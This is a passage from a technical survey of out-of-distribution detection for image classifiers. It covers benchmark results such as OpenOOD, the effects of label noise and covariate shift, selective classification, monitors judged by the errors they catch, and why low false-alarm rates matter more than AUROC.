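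An OOD set that contains ID classes has the opposite effect and makes a detector look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts accepting a familiar object as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets that researchers use with ImageNet, and found many ImageNet objects in some of them. Zhang and colleagues recomputed their own results using only the images that passed this inspection. The AUROC of MSP rose from 75.2% to 84.4% on a set called Species and from 80.6% to 86.0% on Places, a collection of scenes, but hardly changed on iNaturalist. The checked subsets have fewer than 400 images each, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gains on Species and Places.

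### Near-OOD and far-OOD results in OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 corrects many of these problems. It covers 40 methods and has four standard tests, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K) as ID data. Methods with adjustable settings can use separate validation images, and the OOD validation images come from classes that do not appear in the final test. Zhang and colleagues also left out the resized images and, for ImageNet, the Species and Places datasets.

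For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K is too varied for its OOD sets to be divided by content, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how difficult they had proved in experiments. Its near-OOD images are therefore harder partly by definition. They come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that people checked to make sure they contain no ImageNet objects. The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a collection of general photographs.

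These are the AUROCs for five of the methods, with the near-OOD figure before the far-OOD one:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
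| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% | not tested |

No method had the best results on every benchmark. ASH, a method from 2023, removes a network's weaker activations and rescales the rest before computing a score. It had the highest AUROCs on ImageNet-1K among methods applied to an ordinary trained classifier, but it did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10.

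Most of the progress on ImageNet-1K has been on far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. MSP puts 15% of pairs of an ID image and a far-OOD image in the wrong order, compared with 4% for ASH. For near-OOD images, the share only fell from 24% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because researchers mainly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

The highest near-OOD AUROC they report for ImageNet-1K is 82.2%, from combining ASH with a network trained using AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. The same combination reaches 96.1% on far-OOD images. If the scores of ID and OOD images were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with these AUROCs and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 37% of near-OOD images and about 80% of far-OOD images. These conversions are rough because real scores may not follow this pattern.

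The benchmark also reports FPR95, but the paper's definition of it can't be right. That definition counts OOD images as positive and measures the false positive rate at a 95% true negative rate, which would be 5% for every detector. Before using an FPR95 figure from the benchmark's online leaderboard, a reader should check which class the published code treats as positive.

Outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 to 88.3%, by far the highest on that test. But its auxiliary images came from classes similar to those in one of the near-OOD sets, and several methods without auxiliary data did better on far-OOD images. The benefit was narrower than Hendrycks and colleagues had found.

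In OpenOOD, two vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K classified ImageNet more accurately than the standard ResNet-50, at over 81% compared with 76%, but had no clear advantage in OOD detection. Li and colleagues did find an improvement with ViT-G/14, a larger transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. That improvement is therefore more likely to come from the additional data and size than from using a transformer.

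### Familiar objects that look different

OpenOOD also has two "full-spectrum" tests, which add images with covariate shift and count them as ID, so flagging them is an error. In the ImageNet-1K version, the added images come from ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (objects in different artistic styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a newer collection of photographs of the same classes). The OOD images stay the same.

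Most methods' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points. For MSP it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training with AugMix helped again, but the best combination had a near-OOD AUROC of only 69.7%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors should accept these images because a person would still recognise a dog in a cartoon, and because flagging them wastes the classifier's ability to label them correctly. But the ordinary classifier labels only 54.4% of this broader ID set correctly, compared with 76.2% of the standard one. Some alarms counted as false may therefore be useful warnings that the classifier's label is wrong.

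Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the same problem with detectors that learn only one class at a time. When airplanes are the normal class, for example, the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are OOD. They added altered copies of the normal test images. Some were rotated, flipped, cropped or recoloured, and others had one of 19 corruptions, such as noise or fog. They used a nearest-neighbour score with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

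With ResNet-152, the average AUROC was 89.5% on the original test, 68.4% with the rotated, flipped, cropped and recoloured images, and 70.5% with the corrupted ones. With ViT-L/16, a large transformer, it fell much less, from 99.3% to 93.9% and 92.6% respectively.

The largest reported drop, 37.7 points, is for a method called CSI. Its AUROC for airplanes fell from 89.8% to 52.1% when the test included airplanes rotated by 90 degrees. CSI is trained to treat rotated copies of normal images as OOD, so it worked as intended. An airplane on its side is normal in a satellite photograph but not in one taken from beside a runway. Someone has to decide which changes count as normal before using a test like this to judge whether a detector is right.

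Khazaie and colleagues recovered much of the loss by dividing each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction mattered. With the ResNet-152, this raised the AUROC on the two altered tests to 90.9% and 89.4%, but made almost no difference to ViT-L/16. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that normalising features also helps the Mahalanobis distance, which did badly on ImageNet in OpenOOD. In a comparison of scores on 47 ImageNet models, the normalised version was the best score in 34% of cases and the original in 6%.

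On a test with 30 ImageNet classes, ViT-L/16's AUROC was 99.96%, and altering the images lowered it by less than 0.1 points. But the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all 30 classes, so a classifier for products or medical scans that are absent from the pretraining data might not do as well.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

People have carefully checked the labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but many real data sets have labels from crowd workers or websites. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how wrong labels affect detection. They trained 396 classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M, a collection of pictures from shopping websites. Some versions had correct labels, some had real labelling errors, and others had artificial errors at the same rate. They then tested 20 detectors with each classifier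 on seven OOD sets, including digits, satellite images and photographs of food.

When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all models fell by more than 5 points. On Clothing1M, where 38% of the labels were wrong, MSP's best AUROC fell from 77.6% to 66.0%. The best AUROC of GRAM, which uses correlations between features at several depths of the network, fell less, from 91.0% to 89.1%. Artificial label errors spread evenly across all images usually did more damage than real ones, which tend to be concentrated in certain classes and in ambiguous images.

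A large part of the problem is that most detectors cannot separate OOD images from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy on ID images is $a$, the overall AUROC is an average of two others:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

One measure compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images, and a second compares them with misclassified ones. MSP had a median of about 50% on the second measure, which is chance level. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60% on it, and none of the other 16 exceeded 55%.

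If a detector's AUROC against OOD images is 90% for correctly classified ID images and 50% for misclassified ones, its overall AUROC is 88% with a classifier that is 95% accurate and 74% with one that is 60% accurate. The detector separates each kind of ID image from OOD images just as well in both cases. Its weakness on misclassified images has little effect on the overall AUROC on easy data sets, because accurate classifiers make so few mistakes there. For the same reason, a more accurate classifier can raise a detector's AUROC without making the detector any better at separating unfamiliar images from difficult familiar ones.

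The researchers also tried a more realistic task. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on half the species in a collection of birds, or half the models in a collection of aircraft, and used the other half as OOD images. As they added wrong labels, AUROCs moved towards 50%, especially for the most similar species and models.

All four of the more robust detectors used features, and one was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.6% for this version on a CIFAR-10 network trained with correct labels, while OpenOOD reports 73.9% for far-OOD data. The 92.6% is a median over different OOD sets, for the best of several trained networks. With other types of network, the same detector often did worse than chance.

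### Rankings that change with small details

Retraining the same classifier can change which detector looks best, even when the tests differ less than this. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) compared seven scores while changing one detail of the experiment at a time.

Across repeated training runs with different random seeds, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stayed close to 92.7%. But with house numbers as the OOD images, the area under the precision-recall curve for the nearest-neighbour score differed by 44.5 points between its best and worst runs. This score ranked second of the seven scores in one run and last in another. The results were more stable with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, where the energy score, maximum logit and MSP ranked first, second and third in every run.

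Accuracy also depended on how the researchers altered the training images. With cropped and padded images, the energy score separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with 87.1% accuracy, but with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, accuracy was 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Changing the random sample of OOD images had almost no effect, so the instability came from training the network, not from having too few test images. Szyc and colleagues also found that for text classifiers, the choice of random seed could put the scores in almost any order.

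Training choices also matter for larger networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study in which Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. No detector was best for all 56 networks. A lead of one or two points on a single network is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better. OpenOOD averages three training runs for the smaller data sets but has only one for ImageNet-1K, so the same caution applies to its best ImageNet figures.

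If the best detector depends on the network, it might be possible to predict which detector to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, including a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far using another model's features, and used a statistical test to look for groups of scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

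For convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, the energy and the maximum logit most often led on the near group, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on the other groups. For fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few main directions in the features reconstruct an input. The OOD images included one of the resized sets that Zhang and colleagues excluded because of its artefacts. OpenOOD classes the house numbers, scenes and textures as far-OOD for CIFAR, so "near" here means near relative to the other groups.

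Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then chose a shortlist of detection scores for a network without using any OOD data for it. They based the choice on eight measurements of how tightly the network's training features cluster by class. They developed the method on one convolutional network and applied it to another. On average, the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score.

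The shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores. This comparison assumes that the user then picks the best of the eight, which requires OOD data. The shortlists did better than random ones of the same length on the convolutional network, but only about as well on fine-tuned transformers and the 47 ImageNet models. There is little evidence that the method helps with the types of network that people are now more likely to use.

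### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Many recent detectors use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the ID classes, and a detector can flag images that match none of them well. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such methods on the usual OOD sets and three new benchmarks.

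The first new benchmark, ImageNet-X, divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog, are OOD. All the images come from the same collection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising differences in how the photographs were collected. ImageNet-FS-X adds corrupted images, artistic styles and newer photographs to both sides. Wilds-FS-X uses photographs of animals from automatic wildlife cameras and satellite images of buildings and land. Some of its test images come from camera locations or years that are absent from the training data.

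| Test | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sets, easier group | 90.4% | 94.8% | NegLabel |
| Usual sets, harder group | 60.4% | 82.5% | CLIPN-A |
| ImageNet-X | 67.4% | 81.0% | NegPrompt |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 62.3% | 75.1% | NegPrompt |
| Wildlife cameras | 57.6% | 78.7% | NegLabel |
| Satellite images | 51.4% | 56.4% | CoOp |

All nine methods did well on the easier group, which is the same as OpenOOD's far-OOD group for ImageNet. On the harder group, SSB-hard and NINCO, the best AUROC was 82.5%, almost the same as the 82.2% for AugMix with ASH in OpenOOD. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Noda and colleagues combined the images into one set, mostly from SSB-hard, while Zhang and colleagues weighted the two sets equally. Even so, these methods had not closed the near-OOD gap by 2025. Larger models have narrowed it on some tests, but ViT-G/14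 still missed almost half of the ImageNet-OOD images in Li and colleagues' comparison.

The ranking of methods also changed between these tests. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what does not belong to the ID classes, was the best method on ImageNet-X and the worst on the wildlife camera images. But the rankings on ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X were very similar, so changing the appearance of the images lowered the results without much effect on which methods did better.

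Performance fell by 3.7 to 7.3 points from ImageNet-X to ImageNet-FS-X, less than most of the drops in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. Both the models and the tests differ. In OpenOOD, only the ID images change in appearance, so a detector that reacts to style will flag ID cartoons and accept OOD photographs. In ImageNet-FS-X, the OOD images change too, so such a detector is at less of a disadvantage.

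### Whether the hard tests are too hard

Some near-OOD tests are probably harder than most real uses. Noda and colleagues deliberately separated similar classes, and OpenOOD includes its near-OOD sets for ImageNet because detectors did badly on them. In practice, many unfamiliar images might be plainly different from the training data, such as a picture from a blocked camera. A user also may not care whether a classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another.

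Errors in the test data also account for some of the difficulty. MSP's AUROC on SSB-hard was 72.1% for the full set but 75.6% for the 208 images that passed inspection. It was about 80% on NINCO, where people had checked every image.

When the OOD images are a mixture of near-OOD and far-OOD, a detector's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two groups, weighted by how common each group is. With ImageNet-1K, ASH has an AUROC of 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images. If nine in ten OOD images are far-OOD, its overall AUROC is 94%, and if half are, it is 87%. Either group's figure is therefore a poor prediction of overall performance for a user who mostly sees images from the other group, and few users know the mixture in advance.

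Several of the other problems do not depend on near-OOD images. MSP's far-OOD AUROC fell by 13 points when familiar objects changed in appearance. Wrong labels made detection worse on OOD sets that were mostly very different from the training images. In the random-seed experiments, the rankings changed more on house numbers than on the near-OOD set. A user whose unfamiliar inputs are all easy to recognise still has reason to test a detector on their own classifier, with ordinary variation in the familiar images.

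The wildlife and satellite images are the closest of these tests to real use, and detectors did badly on them, but the classifiers were also very inaccurate. Without further training, CLIP correctly labelled only 7.6% of the familiar animals and 20.1% of the familiar satellite images from the same locations or years as the training data. The best additional training raised these figures to 45.4% and 38.6%. People would be unlikely to deploy classifiers this inaccurate, so the results give little evidence of how a detector would perform with an accurate one. It would be more informative to use a wildlife classifier that identifies most familiar species correctly and test it on species its users did not anticipate.

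## Whether to judge a detector by novelty or by the errors it prevents

Most OOD benchmarks count an alarm as correct if the input is unfamiliar, even if the classifier gets it right. People who rely on the classifier usually care more about whether its answer is wrong. Classifiers are more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so a novelty detector should catch some errors. But classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs and get many unfamiliar ones right.

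### Four cases

Suppose that a classifier for animal photographs receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. Some of these show animals outside its classes, which it cannot label correctly, and others show known animals in unusual conditions, such as at night. A detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar images and 2% of the familiar ones, whether or not the classifier is right. The numbers are invented:

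| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,550 images, 171 flagged | 450 images, 9 flagged |
| Unfamiliar | 700 images, 665 flagged | 300 images, 285 flagged |

This detector is excellent at detecting novelty, and 84% of its alarms are on unfamiliar images. But it flags only 294 of the classifier's 750 errors, or 39%. It also flags 836 correct answers, so only 26% of its alarms are on errors.

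Improving the detector would hardly help. A perfect one, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, would catch 300 errors, or 40%. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, and the classifier's error rates are $e_{\text{out}}$ on OOD inputs and $e_{\text{in}}$ on ID inputs, the share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches is

$$\frac{\pi\, e_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{in}}}$$

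With the same error rates but only one unfamiliar image in a hundred, this falls to about 6%.

### Testing monitors on the errors they catch

A runtime monitor rejects unsafe outputs while a system is running. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and out-of-model-scope detection as the task of rejecting all other inputs.

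Whether rejecting an input prevents an error depends on the model as well as the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested models on a periodic function, far from their training data. For 56.3% of the test points, the training data and the period together determine the answer. On these points, a formula that included the period was almost exactly right, while an ensemble of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, although the function's values lie between −1 and 1. A nearest-neighbour detector rejected all of these points, which would prevent the ensemble's errors but needlessly discard the formula's predictions.

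Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photos of house numbers as ID data. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network fail. With two types of network, this gave 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect novelty detector with the true ID and OOD labels. On the sets with new classes, its median detection rate for errors was below 93%, and it did worse on the altered and adversarial images. It also rejected many altered images that the network had labelled correctly. For example, when the researchers made the images three times as bright, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 55.2%. A perfect novelty detector would reject all of those brightened images, even though the network labelled more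 than half of them correctly.

Even 93% is probably much higher than a user would see, because these tests add whole data sets of OOD images. If only 1% of inputs came from new classes, a perfect novelty detector would catch about 14% of the errors of a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images.

The researchers then compared six real monitors. Three were the Mahalanobis distance, MSP and the energy score. Two more combined MSP and the energy score with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations. The sixth was Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. The researchers compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once with novelty as the target and once with errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate for errors, but not for novelty. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the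 target was errors.

A monitor can catch more errors by rejecting more inputs, so this does not make Outside-the-Box the best monitor overall. Guérin and colleagues set the thresholds of the other five monitors to maximise F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate). Finding those thresholds requires labelled test data, so the monitors might rank differently in use.

Aiming to catch errors also changes which training images a monitor should be fitted to. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those mistakes as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the average detection rate of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

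### Selective classification

A classifier that may decline to answer is called a selective classifier. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{answered}), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered})$$

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses the same two measures for language models that choose between options. In the invented example, the system answers 8,870 of the 10,000 images, a coverage of 88.7%, and gets 456 of those wrong, a selective risk of 5.1%. Without the detector, the risk is 7.5%. A perfect error detector would bring the risk to zero with a coverage of 92.5%.

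A low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also known, since a system can avoid all errors by answering nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) therefore defines the risk as infinite when coverage is zero.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, AURC accounts for the classifier's accuracy. A training method that adds easily detected mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the system worse. They found a related problem with ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict whether the classifier is right. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a baseline that averages the softmax over several runs with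 parts of the network randomly switched off. But the baseline's classifier made fewer mistakes, and its AURC was lower, at 6.7% compared with 7.3%.

They then tested detectors from several research fields on many kinds of shift. These are the AURCs of two scores with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet:

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
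| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue images from a different hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance had the lower risk only when there were new classes, and not always then. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would reflect the new classes. No method they tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images, though usually not at detecting OOD images.

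Some earlier comparisons may have underestimated MSP because of rounding. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round many of its probabilities to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank those predictions. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

### The best rule when some inputs are OOD

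If all inputs are familiar, the best policy is to decline those with the highest probability of error, $r(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. MSP ranks inputs in this order if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best rule for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. The system must accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs, and the user chooses a weight $\alpha$ for accepted OOD inputs. The aim is to minimise

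$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{selective risk on ID inputs}) + \alpha\times(\text{share of OOD inputs accepted})$$

When the system accepts exactly the required share, accepting an input $x$ adds $(1-\alpha)\,r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)/t$ to the first part and $\alpha\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the second. It also contributes $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ towards the required share. Dividing the cost by this contribution, and multiplying by the constant $t/(1-\alpha)$, gives the score

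$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The best rule accepts the inputs with the lowest scores until it has accepted enough.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, so the ratio has a weight of 0.9. A blurred photograph of a familiar animal, with an error probability $r(x)$ of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.01, scores about 0.41. A clear photograph of an unknown animal, with $r(x) = 0.02$ and a ratio of 2, scores 1.82. An ordinary photograph, with $r(x) = 0.02$ and a ratio of 0.01, scores about 0.03. The unknown animal and the ordinary photograph have the same error probability, so a detector needs the ratio to separate them. It needs the error probability to separate the blurred photograph from the ordinary one, because their ratios are equal. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases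 where a confidence rule rejects every input although the best rule accepts them all, and cases where the reverse happens.

The difficulty is again that $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only ID data can approximate the best rule for every distribution, extending a result of Fang and colleagues. Their method also uses an unlabelled collection of ID and OOD inputs, such as a log from a system already in use. It estimates the ratio by training a second classifier to tell that collection from the training data.

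With ImageNet as the ID data, SSB-hard as the OOD data and $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined rule had an average cost of 6.4%, compared with 17.5% for MSP and 14.3% for the estimated ratio alone. On NINCO, the figures were 7.4%, 13.6% and 16.7%, in the same order. However, half of the unlabelled images were OOD, and they came from the same data set as the OOD test images. Franc and colleagues report that the method also works with other proportions, but a log can only help with kinds of input it already contains.

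Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested a simpler combination that uses existing novelty scores. Their system accepts an input only if it passes one threshold for novelty and another for confidence, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP lowered the AURC from 9.8% to 7.7% on far-OOD images, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% on near-OOD images.

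These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, chosen with the test labels, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a stricter experiment, the researchers chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them with handwritten digits instead. The F1 score for accepting correctly labelled familiar images was 26.0% with both scores and 24.9% with the better single score. The ideal thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%.

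On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, better training prevented more errors than adding a second score. With ordinary training, the best second score lowered the AURC from 20.2% to 19.6%. A training method that combines stronger image alterations with several ways of stabilising the network lowered it to 17.3% with MSP alone. Novelty benchmarks can fail to show such differences or rank the worse system higher. When Li, Sha and colleagues trained a network with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, it became better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD but worse at ranking its mistakes below its correct predictions in confidence. It also did worse on their joint measures than with ordinary training.

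### The case for keeping novelty as the target

Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count on benchmarks, which come with labels. Unforeseen inputs have no labels, and it may take a specialist to find the right answer. Sometimes there is no defined task, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that novelty is then the natural target, for example in anomaly detection with unlabelled data.

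A detector meant to prevent errors may work well on known errors but still fail on new kinds of input. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared the accuracy of selective classifiers with the best possible accuracy at each level of coverage. The gap grew as inputs moved further from the training data, because the classifiers no longer accepted the easy inputs first. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that current methods correctly reject ambiguous inputs but struggle under distribution shift, and suggested combining them with novelty detection.

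Novelty can also be a reason for review when the output looks right. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a classifier may label the first new scans correctly, but its accuracy was measured on scans from the old machine. An alarm gives the hospital a reason to check the classifier again before relying on it. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection robot whose monitor sorts runs into successes, known failures and OOD cases. The separate OOD category is useful because an operator may already know how to deal with a known failure but needs to investigate an OOD case.

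The main weakness of novelty as a target is that people disagree about what counts as novel. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four types of OOD data and warn that researchers may mistake progress on one type for progress on all. It can be hard to tell even whether a class is new. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents whose creators did not publish definitions of its categories. Some later studies used receipts and business cards as OOD data, but *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that the "budget" category contains receipts and the "resume" category contains business cards.

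### When each target fits

A detector is better judged by the errors it prevents when its alarms are meant to withhold wrong answers and people can establish what the right answers were. The test should then include familiar inputs, in roughly the proportion the system will receive them, and report coverage as well as risk. The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how much harm alarms and misses cause.

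It is better to judge a detector by novelty when its alarms lead to a review, more testing or the collection of more training data, or when nobody can yet say which outputs are wrong. An alarm is then a reason to examine the input, but it isn't evidence that the model has failed. Many unfamiliar conversations with a chatbot, for instance, are harmless.

Many systems need to detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors on familiar ones. In the invented example, the novelty detector misses most of the classifier's errors but catches 285 of the 300 on unfamiliar images. Adding a confidence score for the 450 errors on familiar images would make more sense than replacing the detector.

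## Choosing a threshold and reporting performance at low false-alarm rates

A detector needs a threshold for raising alarms, and in most uses that threshold has to keep false alarms rare. A system that receives 100,000 normal inputs a day produces 1,000 false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 20,000 at a rate of 20%, which few organisations could check. Yet most papers rank detectors by AUROC, which averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight.

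### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Consider two hypothetical detectors. Detector A scores 30% of OOD inputs above every normal input and scores the rest at random. Detector B scores no OOD input above every normal input, but on average it scores OOD inputs slightly higher than normal ones.

To find A's AUROC, pair a random OOD input with a random normal one. In 30% of pairs the OOD input is one that A recognises, so it has the higher score. In the other 70% it has the higher score half the time:

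$$\text{AUROC}_A = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

At a false-alarm rate of $f$, A catches the 30% it recognises and a share $f$ of the rest, or $0.3 + 0.7f$ in total.

For B, let the scores of normal inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and those of OOD inputs one with mean $d$ and the same variance. The difference between an OOD score and an ID score then has mean $d$ and variance 2. Write $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive, and the detection rate is the share of OOD scores above the threshold that lets through a share $1-f$ of normal inputs:

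$$\text{AUROC}_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate}_B = \Phi\big(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.65 requires $d \approx 0.545$. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.326, so B catches $\Phi(0.545 - 2.326) = \Phi(-1.78)$, or about 4%, of out-of-distribution inputs.

| False-alarm rate | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.1% | 0.5% |
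| 1% | 30.7% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 33.5% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 70.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A catches about eight times as many OOD inputs as detector B. Above about 30%, B is slightly better, and because this covers most of the range of false-alarm rates, the two AUROCs are equal.

### What a high AUROC implies

The formula for B also converts any AUROC into a detection rate, provided that both sets of scores are normal with the same variance:

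| AUROC | Catches at 0.1% | Catches at 1% | Catches at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 95% |

An AUROC of 0.95 sounds excellent, but a detector of this kind misses half of all OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Real scores need not be normally distributed, and detector A shows how far off the conversion can be. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors on three OOD sets each, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the formula predicts five of the six detection rates to within a percentage point. For the sixth, ODIN on house numbers, the formula predicts 56%, and ODIN caught 49%. A false-alarm rate of 5% is fairly high, though. At lower rates, the detection rate depends on the extreme tail of the scores for normal inputs, and AUROC contains very little information about that tail.

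### Reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

An alternative is to fix a low false-alarm rate and report how much the detector catches at that rate. This was already common in computer security when *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for it in privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by their average accuracy or AUROC.

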